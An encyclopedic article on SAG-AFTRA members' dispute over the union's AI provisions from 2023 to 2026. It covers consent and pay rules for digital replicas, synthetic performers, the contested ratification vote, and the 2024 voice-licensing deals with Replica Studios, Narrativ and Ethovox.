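# The Dispute Among SAG-AFTRA Members over the Union's AI Deals, 2023 to 2026

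## What the 2023 contract let studios do with AI

SAG-AFTRA is the US labor union for about 160,000 actors, stunt performers, singers, broadcasters and other media workers. Its members have disagreed about how it should respond to artificial intelligence since its 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios. The union's leaders have bargained for consent and pay whenever a company copies a performer's voice or likeness. Some members, including the actors Justine Bateman, Matthew Modine and Shaan Sharma, think such deals make AI replicas normal and want human roles closed to AI.

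The 2023 agreement, called the TV/Theatrical contract, covers films, scripted television and streaming. SAG-AFTRA negotiates it with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streamers. Formal talks opened on June 7, 2023 and ended without a deal on July 12, as the old contract expired. The actors went on strike two days later and stayed out for 118 days, until the two sides reached a tentative agreement on November 8. SAG-AFTRA (2023) told its members the deal was worth more than $1 billion in new pay and benefit funding.

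A tentative deal has to pass votes by the negotiating committee, the national board and the members. In 2023 Fran Drescher, then the union's president, chaired the committee, and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, was chief negotiator. The committee approved the deal unanimously on November 8, and the strike stopped just after midnight. SAG-AFTRA's *Constitution* (2021) allows the national board, an elected body of up to 80 people, to approve collective bargaining agreements and order a referendum. Board members' votes are weighted so that each local branch counts in proportion to its membership, according to the union's guide to its governance. The board approved the deal on November 10 by 86% to 14%. Ratification takes a majority of the members who vote. They ratified the contract on December 5 by 78.33% to 21.67%, on a turnout of 38.15%, SAG-AFTRA (2023)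 reported.

The union summarized the terms for voters in its *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), and SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) contains the exact wording. Most of the AI rules took effect about 90 days after the union notified the AMPTP of ratification, though producers agreed to follow them earlier where feasible. The rules ran until June 30, 2026. A successor contract, which members approved by over 91% according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, changed some of them.

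### Replicas made on the job

An employment-based digital replica is a copy of a performer's voice or likeness that a producer makes in connection with a job under the contract. The performer physically takes part, typically by standing for a scan, so that the producer can show them in material they did not perform.

A producer needs the performer's consent to make the replica and has to give 48 hours' notice before the scan, or notice at the time of hiring if the performer is hired less than 48 hours before it. The consent must be "clear and conspicuous", and the performer has to sign or initial it separately, in the employment contract or another document. A bold paragraph without that signature would not be enough, according to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*. In the same document, the union told members that a producer could refuse to hire someone who declined a scan. It wrote that producers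 had already made scans a condition of employment, and that performers would now at least know before taking the job.

The producer also needs the performer's consent to use the replica in the same film or show, if it appears in photography or on a sound track that the performer did not record. To get this consent, the producer must supply a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". The parties did not define "reasonably specific". SAG-AFTRA told members it was confident that an arbitrator would require a specific description, and that a producer who wanted to go beyond the agreed use would have to ask for consent again. The performer can give this consent in the employment contract when hired.

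The rules on use have an exception for when the photography or sound track "remains substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". The parties also left this phrase undefined. SAG-AFTRA's plain-language guide, *Digital Replicas 101*, described the exception as one for "minor changes", but the contract does not expressly limit it that way. The contract wording refers to the script as well as to what the performer did, and joins the alternatives with "and/or". The rules also do not apply when studios use digital effects, as they had long done, to show stunts too dangerous for any human or scenes where nobody could recognize the performer, such as those with a masked character.

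Pay follows a separate rule. Where a replica performs scenes that the performer would otherwise have played in person, the producer estimates how many production days those scenes would have taken. The estimate must be in good faith and rest on objective criteria. The performer then earns his or her daily rate, or the contract minimum if that is higher, for each of those days. Three exceptions apply:

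- The performer's existing pay would have covered the extra days.
- The performer appeared in person in the same scene. The contract's example is an actor filmed in the front seat of a car whom the producer digitally moves to the back seat.
- The performer works under Schedule F, the part of the contract for people with high guaranteed pay. The threshold for a film was $65,000, rising to $80,000 a year after ratification.

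Suppose an actor takes a film job at $1,500 a day, a rate above the minimum. She works two days in person and earns $3,000. The producer then uses her digital replica in more scenes and estimates that she would have needed three days to play them. That adds $4,500, for a total of $7,500. If she was scanned on a separate day that she wasn't already being paid for, she earns another $1,500. If the replica scenes stay in the film, they also count toward her residuals, the payments performers receive when a production is shown again or in a new market.

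The same actor might instead be paid $12,000 for a major role in a one-hour television episode, a fee that covers up to eight days of work. If she works three days and her replica does the equivalent of three more, she still receives $12,000, because the fee would have covered all six days had she worked them herself. Apart from the invented fee, this example comes from the contract, where it illustrates when no further payment is due.

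A producer who wants to use the replica in a different production must get new consent and bargain separately. The performer gives that consent before the new use rather than when first hired. For planned groups of projects, such as a trilogy, the producer can get consent at the first hiring if the consent identifies and describes the use in each project. It then holds only if the performer also has a job on the later film or has died by the time production starts. The bargained pay can't be lower than the day performer rate, or the minimum in another union contract if that contract covers the use. A producer owes no additional pay if the performer was under Schedule F when the replica was made.

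The employer owns the replica throughout. The union compared this to film clips, which studios also own but cannot reuse in other productions without permission and payment. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) acknowledged that the AMPTP agreement has no rules on how studios must store replicas, leaving that to state privacy laws. The bulletin also said that studios could keep using a replica during a future strike, but only in the ways the performer had agreed to beforehand.

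A performer's consent also stays valid after death unless the performer explicitly limited it. If a producer needs consent that a dead performer never gave, it must ask whoever controls the performer's rights, usually the estate. The union decides only if the producer cannot find that representative. Some members asked why consent did not expire at death. SAG-AFTRA replied that state laws, even in California, gave a dead actor's likeness little protection in films, so the clause added a safeguard that many performers would not otherwise have.

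### Replicas of people who were not hired

The contract uses the term "independently created digital replica" for a recognizable actor put into a film without being employed in the role. To qualify, the replica must give the clear impression of being a real, identifiable performer, and it must play a character rather than the performer as himself or herself. A scan from an earlier job still falls under the rules for employment-based replicas when a studio uses it in a new film.

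The producer needs the performer's signed consent before the use, again with a reasonably specific description, and has to bargain over the price. The contract sets no minimum, and SAG-AFTRA told members they could decide the least they would accept. Pension and health contributions apply to whatever the producer pays, and the rules on consent after death are the same as for replicas made on the job.

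Studios do not need consent, however, for uses that the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution, would protect. The parties' list of examples, which they said was incomplete, includes comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, docudramas, and historical or biographical works. The exception covers such works only to the extent that the First Amendment would protect the use. The exception does not cover employment-based replicas.

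### Altered performances and background actors

Digital alteration means changing a performance that the actor has already recorded. The producer needs the performer's consent, which the performer can sign as part of the employment contract and which must include a reasonably specific description of the change. The exception for material that remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded" also applies to alterations. The parties set no separate fee for altering a principal performer's work.

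The contract also exempted a long list of ordinary post-production work. Producers can change cosmetics, wardrobe, timing, pitch, clarity and visual effects without asking, and can make "an adjustment in dialogue or narration". They can alter an actor's lips or voice to fit a foreign language. They can also change dialogue to sell a film in a particular market, for instance by removing talk of a plane crash from the airline version. Producers can still use dubbing and doubles wherever the older contract terms allowed them.

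The contract has separate replica rules for background actors, who fill out crowds and street scenes. The notice period is again 48 hours, and consent can go in the voucher the actor signs for the day's work. An actor who is scanned on a day without other work earns a day's pay. SAG-AFTRA explained that this payment also covers use of the replica in the same film, so the producer owes nothing extra for additional days the replica appears in the background. If the producer uses the replica in a principal role, the actor earns at least the minimum principal rate for the days the part would have taken, plus any residuals. If the producer digitally moves a background actor's lips to add dialogue, the actor is also upgraded to day performer.

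To use a background actor's digital replica in another production, the producer must get new consent and negotiate pay, starting from the daily minimum for background actors. The producer cannot get that consent when hiring the actor for the first production, even if the films are part of a trilogy.

The contract also limits studios' use of digital replicas to replace background actors. It covers a set number of background positions per day, which in the West Coast zones rose to 25 for television and 85 for films. Producers cannot use replicas to fill those positions or to avoid hiring the particular actor they scanned. These rules do not apply to "tiling", the established practice of repeating footage of a group to make a crowd look larger.

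### Synthetic performers

The contract defines a synthetic performer as a figure that looks like a human actor but is not recognizable as any real one. The figure must also have no human voice actor, must not be a digital replica, and must play a role for which the production has employed nobody. The union and the studios agreed in writing that human performance matters and that synthetic performers could affect employment.

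If a producer uses a synthetic performer in a human role that it would otherwise have filled under the contract, it must notify SAG-AFTRA and give the union a chance to bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". DLA Piper's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA collective bargaining agreement* (2023) noted that opponents such as Bateman wanted the practice barred altogether. Non-human characters are exempt because studios had long created them digitally without actors.

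In the film example above, the replica's three days of work cost the producer $4,500. If the producer uses a synthetic performer instead, no actor has to consent or be paid a daily rate. The union receives notice and can bargain for "consideration", but it may get nothing. SAG-AFTRA pointed out that consideration is a broader legal term than pay and could include other benefits. The union had not yet decided who would receive any money. It said it knew of no widespread plan to use synthetic performers, and that its staff would work out a process with the negotiating committee.

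Individual performers have a claim only when a producer prompts a generative AI system with an actor's name and a facial feature, for example by asking for a woman with that actor's eyes. If the producer intended the resemblance and the feature is recognizable in the result, the producer must get the actor's consent and bargain with her. The rule covers eyes, nose, mouth and ears, and the First Amendment exception applies. A producer who uses features from three actors this way must bargain with all three and get their consent, but then does not have to bargain further with the union.

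Disputes over the rules on replicas, alterations and synthetic performers go to arbitration. The arbitrator can only award money, and so cannot order a studio to take a replica out of a film.

### Training AI on members' work

Generative AI systems learn patterns from existing material, which can include past films and shows. The contract does not ban training these systems on members' performances or require payment for it. Producers agreed only to meet regularly with the union to discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" when recordings made under this or earlier contracts are used to train systems to create synthetic performers.

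SAG-AFTRA told members it could not have won an outright ban in that round of talks. Courts were still hearing cases on whether training requires permission, and the US Copyright Office was studying the question. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, had a clause in its contract reserving the right to object to training. SAG-AFTRA said it kept the same right without such a clause.

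Each producer also agreed to meet with the union under confidentiality agreements at least twice a year, if the union asked, to discuss the producer's current and planned uses of generative AI. The two sides promised to start negotiating the generative AI terms again six months before the contract expired.

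## The fight over ratifying the 2023 contract

Members had until December 5 to vote on these terms. In its first message to them, on November 8, the union praised the deal's "unprecedented provisions for consent and compensation", and the next day it called the deal "revolutionary", according to Jacobin's *In SAG-AFTRA Ratification Vote, AI Is the Biggest Source of Contention* (2023). Some members soon began campaigning against it under the hashtag #SAGAFTRAVoteNo and raising objections at the union's question-and-answer sessions. They had other complaints, but TheWrap reported a week before the deadline that AI was the main one.

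### Synthetic performers in human roles

Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker with a computer science degree, had advised the union on AI and once served on its board. On November 7, the day before the deal, she posted a list of six things she thought it needed. *Justine Bateman Lays Out AI Protections Needed to End Strike* (Davis, 2023) reproduces the list. In one item, she challenged the studios to decide whether they were still in the film business. The other five could have been contract terms, and the deal did not fully meet any of them.

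| What Bateman asked for | What the contract allowed |
|---|---|
| Only a human can count as playing a human character | No such definition, only a statement that human performance is important |
| No synthetic performers in place of human actors | Synthetic performers, after notice to the union and a chance to bargain |
| Scans for the current project only, and only for scenes that would put the actor in mortal danger | Scans for any kind of scene with the actor's consent, and reuse in other projects with new consent |
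| No dead actors, unless the studio makes a separate deal with the estate | Dead actors, if they consented in life or if the estate (or, failing that, the union) consents |
| No scanning of background actors | Scanning with consent and pay, but no use of replicas to fill the required background positions |

Bateman accepted some replicas, which she called "digital doubles". At a conference on November 8, she said they required consent and compensation, Axios' *Justine Bateman says generative AI has no place in entertainment* reported. But she thought AI should replace an actor only where a stunt would endanger someone's life, so she would have allowed far fewer replicas than the deal did. She also insisted that humans play human characters. The writers' and directors' unions had both gotten their members defined as human that year. In KCRW's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA’s contract’s AI language*,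 Bateman said she had advised SAG-AFTRA to do the same for performers.

She obtained the agreement before the union had published even a summary, and on November 11 she went through its AI terms in a thread on X. She began by crediting the leadership with "much effort" and said she had saved the most serious issue for the end, mxdwn reported. The Mary Sue's *Justine Bateman Still Has Concerns About the AMPTP’s AI Provisions* summarized her points, which mostly match the contract:

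- Studios could change a replica's clothes, makeup or physical position without consent. The contract's list of exempt post-production changes does include wardrobe and cosmetics. It doesn't mention physical position, though it ends with "other similar purposes".
- Actors might get no pay when a studio used their replica in a sequel. This was true only of performers under Schedule F.
- Studios owed no minimum payment for an independently created replica, and needed no consent for parodies or for biographical and historical works. This was correct, as long as the First Amendment would protect the use.
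- A studio could put a background actor's replica in a principal role. It could, with consent and at the principal rate. Bateman's complaint was that the actor would never get to play the part.
- Studios could cast "AI objects", meaning synthetic performers, as human characters, and so make whole films without actors. This was the issue she had saved for last, and the contract did allow it.

Bateman expected replicas to cost jobs as well. In a post that AIPressRoom quoted, she wrote that famous actors could use them to "double or triple-book themselves", which would leave less work for everyone else. The law firm Loeb & Loeb recorded the same objection in *Some Object to the AI Provisions of the SAG-AFTRA Tentative Television Deal* (2023). Passoja, a self-described AI nerd who spoke to LAist, also imagined actors working on one set while their replicas worked elsewhere. He too expected job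 losses, and worried most about stunt performers and people who play non-human characters, whom the rule on synthetic performers does not protect.

Bateman compared the union's approval of synthetic performers to "a thumbs-up for studios/streamers using non-union actors", according to Hyperallergic's *AI Protections Prove Polarizing Among SAG Members*. She also argued that films without actors would need no sets or crews, so the deal "throws every crew member under the bus". Drescher responded on a November 13 video call with members, saying "nobody was thrown under the bus" and accusing critics of using social media to advance a "personal agenda", according to Screen Daily.

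Anne-Marie Johnson, a member of the national board, went further than Bateman. "There should be no AI", she said, and unless it was kept out, "everything we achieved is for naught". Movieguide's *Why SAG-AFTRA Deal Did Not Receive Full Approval from National Board* quoted her alongside Crabtree-Ireland's reply that the union had never managed to "just block technology from advancing" and was better off steering it. He admitted that neither this contract nor any other could guarantee that AI would not harm the craft of acting.

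SAG-AFTRA wrote in its FAQs that its goal was "to put guardrails around AI, not wholly ban it". Under federal labor law, unions and employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but they discuss other subjects only if both agree to. The union said AI fell partly into each group and that nobody could yet say where the line was. It also warned that a ban could have unintended consequences, because the union had no control over companies it did not bargain with. It said that without the new clause on synthetic performers, the studios would have been free to replace actors with them.

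These arguments are a stronger reply to Johnson than to Bateman. Bateman's definition would have applied only to human characters in productions that the contract already covered. Writers and directors had obtained comparable wording. When asked why actors had not, the union said the three agreements reflected differences in the members' work. It didn't say whether it had sought such a definition and failed to get it. Bateman complained that the leaders "did not take my guidance", according to TheWrap's *Justine Bateman Slams SAG-AFTRA Deal’s AI Provisions*. The union said it had considered the guidance of all its experts, who had disagreed about the best approach.

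Shaan Sharma, another board member, said that if a replica doesn't give a clear impression of being a particular actor, "none of the protections apply". That is roughly right for an individual actor whose work helped train an AI system. Unless the producer used her name and a facial feature in a prompt, only the union could bargain over the result.

### Consent as a condition of getting work

Sharma had been an alternate on the negotiating committee, and he voted against the deal as a board member. His main objection was that actors who wanted to work would have to let the studio replicate them. "Consent at the time of employment isn't consent", he said in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections*. "It's coercion." Sara Cravens, a voice actor, made the same point on Instagram, saying that if she refused, the job would go to someone who agreed. She asked why the contract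 didn't forbid studios from making consent a condition of employment.

They were right about the contract, as the union acknowledged in its FAQs. The union gave the same answer after ratification in *A.I. Consent* (2024), and added that studios could no longer surprise actors on set with a demand for a scan. Advance notice mainly helps actors who can afford to look for other work.

The pressure Sharma described is strongest when a studio wants to use an actor's replica in the film or show it is hiring her for. If the studio later asks to use the replica in another project and she refuses, she loses whatever it would have paid for that use, but she has already done the original job.

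The actor Matthew Modine, who had run against Drescher for the presidency in 2021 and also voted against the deal as a board member, published a letter called "When Consent is Not Consensual" on Thanksgiving, November 23. Showbiz411 printed it in full. Modine acknowledged "improvements and gains" in the deal but wrote that "consent is surrender". He predicted that the deal would divide members. Established actors could refuse and negotiate their own terms, while others would give in because they needed the money or the credit. Members who still refused would lose jobs to those who had agreed. Eventually, he wrote, studios would turn to synthetic performers "cobbled together from dead actors", who would need no consent and pay no union dues.

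The first part of this prediction follows because studios are free to reject actors who refuse. The part about dead actors is generally true only if the studio blends them into a face nobody recognizes, because the rules on consent after death cover recognizable actors.

Modine also claimed that once a studio had scanned an actor, it could recreate that actor "whenever and however the contract holder chooses forever". The contract does not allow this. A studio generally needs new consent for a different production, unless it identified and described that project when it hired the actor. Modine's claim that studios would own the scans forever is better supported, because the contract sets no date for deleting them.

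Sharma doubted that consent would do much to protect actors without strong representation. In an NPR report carried by WEMU (2023), he said studios "could get you to agree for a buck". A studio could do this with an independently created replica, but it owed most performers the daily minimum when it reused a replica from an earlier job. Sharma also objected that studios could sell replicas to third parties. The union answered that a buyer would need the actor's consent for any future use, but conceded that bankruptcy law might create exceptions.

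In the same report, Bateman predicted that studios would scan every performer as routinely as they fitted costumes, and said each performer would have to bring a legal challenge over unauthorized use. She overlooked the contract's arbitration process. The union said it would pursue grievances against anyone who used a member's replica without consent.

### Voting before the full text was out

The union released an 18-page summary on November 13, and voting opened the next day. In the referendum booklet, dated November 16, SAG-AFTRA urged members to vote yes and promised the full agreement "in the coming weeks, as is customary". Many members complained that they could not read what they were voting on. Sharma, who had seen the whole contract, said part of the delay was because union staff needed time to work out the final wording with the AMPTP.

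Under pressure from members, the union published all 128 pages of the tentative agreement on November 24, according to Bleeding Cool's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Full Details of Tentative Agreement to Members*. Voting was ten days in, with eleven left, so members who had already voted had done so without the full text. The union had never before released a full agreement ahead of a ratification vote, as the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA members easily ratify new contract after actors’ strike* noted.

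The summary disclosed most of the AI terms in dispute, including the "substantially as scripted" exception, the lack of extra pay for Schedule F performers and the phrase "appropriate consideration, if any". It left out that a studio could refuse to hire someone who declined a scan, which members had to look for in the FAQs.

Modine thought the board had been poorly informed as well. He wrote that its members sat through a "Readers Digest explanation" of the contract, and that Crabtree-Ireland told them they did not need to read or discuss all of it. He also objected that the union was spending members' dues to promote a yes vote without presenting the arguments against ratification.

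During the campaign, someone made a deepfake, a realistic AI-generated video, in which Crabtree-Ireland appeared to make false statements about the contract and urge members to reject it. In his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee the following April, he said the caption included a disclaimer in fine print, but many members missed it and asked him why he opposed his own deal (*Written Testimony of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland*, 2024). He did not know who had made the video. He said Instagram removed it voluntarily after five days, by which time tens of thousands of people had seen it (America's Work Force Union Podcast, *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*). Nobody has shown how many votes it changed.

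### Settling now or holding out

Modine wanted the negotiators to go back to work on AI and consent, and he argued that this would not endanger the deal's other gains. A no vote would have sent the deal back to the negotiating committee and the board, who could have resumed the strike.

On November 15, Crabtree-Ireland told an audience at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that the union "couldn't have stopped AI no matter how long" it stayed on strike. He said the protections were strong but not perfect. He argued that the union had settled at the peak of its leverage, and that striking into the holidays would probably have weakened it.

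The argument about leverage matters more here, since Bateman and Sharma were asking for better terms, which they could have had without stopping AI everywhere. It is also hard to test. The studios had already made concessions on AI. The Mary Sue reported that days before the strike ended, they made what they called a final offer, with language suggesting they wanted to own dead actors' likenesses in perpetuity. The union rejected it and got a consent rule instead. But a longer strike would have been expensive. The Los Angeles Times cited federal estimates that 45,000 entertainment and sound-recording jobs had disappeared since the writers went on strike in May.

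Drescher argued that the union needed something in writing to improve on later. "If there's no language on the page, there's nowhere to start to build", she said on November 14. She also argued that AI was changing so fast that the union would never catch up without terms in this contract. SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*, a page for members, called the deal "an important starting point" for the next negotiations, two and a half years away.

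Critics thought early concessions would be hard to reverse. Bateman had warned on the day of the deal that unless actors took a stand at once, "you're never going to get it back". Brock Powell, an actor and voice artist who voted no, said he had often heard that the union would get more in three years. But he said that when a union gives things away in one contract, "it makes it really hard to gain things back".

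Drescher was less patient with critics than Crabtree-Ireland. She called them "naysayers" who had exploited the union's momentum to "gain a voice for themselves", and asked members to listen with an open mind if they hadn't been "poisoned by contrarians". After the vote, Crabtree-Ireland called the critics' concerns about AI "legitimate" and said he wanted to keep working with them, though he still thought the union had taken the best approach available.

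### The votes

The board's vote of 86% to 14% was the first sign of a split among the union's leaders. TheWrap counted nine dissenters out of 75 board members, while RightsTech's *SAG-AFTRA Board Members Explain ‘No’ Votes* and Movieguide reported "at least eight" out of 80. Either count is consistent with the 14% because the board weights its members' votes.

Turnout was 38.15%, the union's highest for a contract ratification. Of those who voted, 78.33% approved the contract, compared with 92% in 2014, 76% in 2017 and 74% in 2020. Among screenwriters, 99% of voters had approved the deal that ended their own strike that autumn.

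Crabtree-Ireland told the Associated Press that "99% of members probably" would have ratified the contract without the AI issue (Dalton, 2023, *SAG-AFTRA strike that crippled Hollywood is officially over*). This is doubtful, because about a quarter of voters rejected the 2017 and 2020 contracts, before generative AI had become an urgent issue in Hollywood. Some opponents in 2023 also had other grievances. Powell, for example, objected to the terms on residuals and on access to streaming data.

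Members had to accept or reject the raises and the AI rules together, so those who voted yes did not necessarily endorse the AI terms. Some yes voters did like the AI rules. Jessica Brown, a background actor whom a Marvel production had scanned during the pandemic, voted yes because she thought the negotiators "really came through" for background actors on AI.

The result also only partly shows what working screen actors thought. Dalton reported that about 145,000 members could vote, but only about 60,000 of them worked under the contract and had gone on strike. At the reported turnout, roughly 43,000 members voted yes and 12,000 voted no. The union did not report how the actors who worked under the contract voted.

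## Voice licensing deals from 2024 and the actors who objected

On January 9, 2024, five weeks after members ratified the TV/Theatrical contract, SAG-AFTRA announced an agreement with Replica Studios, an Australian AI voice company. Under the TV/Theatrical contract, a studio makes replicas of the actors it hires, but Replica copied the voices of actors who chose to sign with it and licensed the copies to other companies, mainly video game developers. Sarah Elmaleh, a voice actor who chaired the union's video game bargaining, explained in Aftermath's *SAG-AFTRA’s AI Voice Acting Deal Was A Powder Keg* that each license would require the developer to honor the same protections and pay.

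Members did not vote on the Replica deal. *Replica Studios AMA with Zeke Alton* (2024), a set of slides from the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), explains that a contract with a whole group of employers, such as the TV/Theatrical contract, goes to a members' vote. When the union bargains with a single employer, its staff negotiate on the basis of existing contracts, and either the national board or a smaller executive committee approves the result. Aftermath reported that the union told members it never holds a union-wide vote on single-employer deals. But the slides mention a Netflix agreement that went to a full referendum, so the union could have held a vote on the Replica deal, though it would have been unusual.

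### What the Replica agreement required

The union's announcement praised the deal without giving its terms. After members complained, the union published the contract, a summary and an FAQ the next day, and held a town hall meeting.

The agreement set separate time limits on consent for each stage of making and using a replica, according to NAVA:

- An actor could let Replica develop a model of his or her voice for one year.
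- An actor could let Replica use recordings in a foundational model, the general voice model on which individual replicas are built, for three years.
- A developer could use the replica as a temporary voice while making a game for two years, with an option to renew for one more.
- For use in a finished game, an actor could consent to only one project at a time.

Before an actor consented to a game, Replica had to provide a "full and forthright description" of the use, including the game's name or code name, its genre, the size of the role, and the character's gender, race and ethnicity. Replica also had to disclose whether the voice would appear in advertising or in sexual, religious or political material. If any of this changed, it had to ask for the actor's consent again. These terms were clearer than the undefined "reasonably specific description" promised to screen actors.

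Pay was tied to "scale", the minimum in the union's main video game contract, the Interactive Media Agreement. An actor earned scale for a four-hour recording session and twice that for six hours. These fees covered only making the model. When a developer licensed the replica for a game it planned to sell, the actor earned scale plus a secondary payment for the first 300 lines or 3,000 words, and scale again for each further 300 lines or 3,000 words. An actor whose replica spoke 900 lines would earn at least three times scale plus the secondary payment. For temporary use during development, the developer paid twice scale and could generate unlimited dialogue for two years.

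The deal covered scripted dialogue for main roles and background voices. According to Loeb & Loeb's *SAG-AFTRA Signs Agreement for Use of AI Voices in Internal Development* (2024), it did not cover AI-generated situational dialogue, which the parties left for separate negotiation.

Replica had to keep the voice replicas secure, tell actors about any data breach and take responsibility for developers who broke the rules. It also had to give the union the information needed to check a claim. It promised only to try to develop a way of tracking how each replica was used. Games that used AI replicas had to include a disclosure in their credits.

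Replica could also build a voice from old recordings, if the actor consented and received at least union scale. The law firm Lewis Silkin considered this one of the more controversial terms. When an actor died, the right to consent passed to the estate.

### Who the "affected members" were

SAG-AFTRA announced that the deal had been approved by "affected members of the union’s voiceover performer community". Many well-known game actors replied that they had never heard of it. Steve Blum, who has voiced characters in more than 300 games, wrote that "Nobody in our community approved this that I know of" and asked whom the union meant. Elias Toufexis, an actor in *Starfield* and *Deus Ex*, wrote that no one had asked his opinion, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Video game actors speak out after union announces AI voice deal*. Yong Yea said every voice actor he knew had learned of the deal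 that day on Twitter. Veronica Taylor, the English voice of Ash in *Pokémon*, asked how it could have passed "without notice or vote".

The phrase referred to the union's negotiating committee for video games, which has 13 members and, as NAVA noted, pushes to negotiate and approve every single-employer deal in its field. GameSpot's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Full Terms Of AI Voice Agreement After Backlash From Members* contrasted the announcement with the union's FAQ, which identified who had negotiated the deal. Erika Ishii, who acts in *Apex Legends*, asked whether any of those who signed off was a working voice actor. At least Elmaleh, who chaired the committee, was. But the phrase suggested that the union had consulted the wider group of actors whose voices Replica might copy, which it had not done.

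Some of the anger came from a misunderstanding. Aftermath reported that some actors first thought the union had settled its long-running talks with the large game companies, including Activision and Electronic Arts. Members had authorized a strike against those companies in September 2023, partly over AI. Elmaleh clarified that the deal bound only Replica and that the union still needed an agreement with the game companies.

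Allegra Clark, another *Apex Legends* actor, objected even to the narrower deal. She called it "unbelievably shady" to approve an AI agreement during those talks, when members had been working under an expired contract for more than a year. Crabtree-Ireland answered that the agreement would not affect the talks, but in the same statement he said it "sets a model for our industry" and he hoped more companies would adopt similar agreements. If the union intended the terms as a model, actors who never planned to work with Replica also had a reason to want a say in them.

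Crabtree-Ireland also said the deal built on "the terms approved by 80% of our members just a month ago". He was referring to the TV/Theatrical contract, which does not cover video games. The 80% figure was also wrong as a share of the membership, because only about 30% of eligible members had voted for the contract.

### Wanting the work and not a fee for a copy

Some actors objected to AI replicas themselves, so better consultation would not have satisfied them. Kamran Nikhad asked whether the union's leaders understood "that we actually like working". Game World Observer reported that he wanted to act in big-budget games himself, not have his replica do it. Taylor asked why developers couldn't use "the actual actor", and called AI replacement "a slippery slope downward", according to GamesHub. Xander Mobus, the announcer in *Super Smash Bros.*, told the union's leaders: "You ain’t licensors,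 you are a labor union!" Greg Baldwin, who acted in *Avatar: The Last Airbender*, said he would not sign his own "pink slip".

The union replied that nobody had to take part. In its FAQ, it acknowledged that some members opposed any use of AI in entertainment, but said others were "eager to embrace new income streams". Being able to refuse helps an actor whose only worry is that a company will copy his own voice, but it doesn't resolve Nikhad's or Taylor's objections, because an actor who refuses still has to compete for roles with the replicas of actors who agreed. Aftermath made a similar point about newcomers, many of whom start out by recording background chatter. A developer could now get that chatter from a famous actor's replica, which can be in any number of games at once. The agreement allowed replicas to be used this way as long as the lines were scripted.

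The minimum rates made replacing actors less attractive in finished games, since a developer had to pay at least scale for every 300 lines. They offered less protection during development, when a developer could pay twice scale for two years of unlimited temporary dialogue. That could easily cost less than bringing an actor back to record each new draft of the script.

Caroline Kwan, an actor and streamer, doubted that actors with little bargaining power could really refuse. Shaan Sharma had made the same argument about the 2023 contract. The pressure was less direct with Replica, because an actor who turned it down did not lose a job she had already been offered, though a developer might later choose a voice replica over her.

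The union also argued that the business was already developing without it. Foreign and non-union companies were setting terms that the union considered below members' expectations at best and "highly exploitative" at worst. Tara Strong, who has voiced many cartoon characters, told Aftermath that she had to send cease-and-desist letters to websites offering copies of her voice. She wasn't sure anyone could stop the practice. Her experience supports the union's claim that refusing to sign would not have kept AI out of voice acting, but the Replica agreement placed no limits on those websites.

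Tim Friedlander, NAVA's president, said a contract is "only going to go so far" and wanted laws that would protect everyone who had ever recorded audio. According to SAG-AFTRA's timeline of its AI work, Tennessee passed a law against unauthorized voice cloning soon afterward, in March 2024. In September, California's governor signed two bills that the union supported. One limits the enforcement of vague contracts that would let a replica replace a person's work, and the other protects dead performers from unauthorized replicas.

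### The Narrativ and Ethovox agreements

The union made two more voice deals that year. In August 2024 it announced an agreement with Narrativ, an online marketplace where advertisers hire voice replicas for audio ads. On October 28 it announced one with Ethovox, a company owned and managed by voice actors. Members again did not vote on the deals, but this time the union named the committees that had approved each one.

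| | Replica Studios | Narrativ | Ethovox |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company makes | Replicas of individual voices, mainly for games | Replicas of individual voices for audio ads | A general voice model in which no performer is recognizable |
| Consent | For each game, after a detailed description | For each ad, after seeing the script | Once, for as long as Ethovox uses the model |
| Minimum pay | Scale for recording, then scale for every 300 lines in a finished game | The union's usual minimums for audio ads | Session fees, plus a share of at least 3.6% of gross revenue |
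| Withdrawal | The performer can opt out of new works | The performer can leave, and Narrativ must delete the replica and recordings | None while Ethovox uses the model, but consent lapses if Ethovox sells it, until the union accepts the buyer's commitments |
| Approval | Video game negotiating committee, then the national board or executive committee | Commercials committee and national executive committee | Corporate and educational committee and national executive committee |

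Narrativ's terms gave performers the most control. A performer lists the products she won't promote and the lowest rate she will take, which can't be below the union minimum. An advertiser then sends her a script, and she can accept it, decline it or ask for more money. Narrativ cannot use her voice to train a foundational model, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) on the company.

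Crabtree-Ireland said it was understandable that not all members would be interested, but that those who were now had "a safe option". Erin Fritch, who co-chaired the commercials committee, said on SAG-AFTRA's podcast that each member could choose, and that those who took part would be paid as if they had done the job in person. Like the defense of the Replica deal, these statements are about performers who sign up and don't address the effect on those who would rather record the ads themselves.

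Ethovox instead wanted recordings to train a foundational model, which other companies could license and use as the basis for replicas. Since the model blends many voices, performers do not approve each use. SAG-AFTRA's *Ethovox Foundational Voice Model Agreement* (2024) set the session fee at $563 for the first hour and $148 for each additional half hour. Ethovox also had to share at least 3.6% of the model's gross revenue among the performers, in proportion to the hours of audio each contributed.

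Suppose a performer records for two hours and earns $859. If the model contains 200 hours of audio and brings in $1 million, the performers share at least $36,000, and she receives at least $360 for her 1% of the audio. Ethovox pays another 18.75% of both amounts into the union's health and retirement plans. Her continuing income depends almost entirely on the model's sales.

Still, the agreement guaranteed payment for AI training, which the Hollywood studios had only promised to discuss. Ethovox had to get written consent and pay for every recording, including old ones. It also had to send the union quarterly revenue reports and allow an audit of its books on request. The agreement was due to expire on October 31, 2025, unless both sides extended it.

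### Replica's closure and the video game strike

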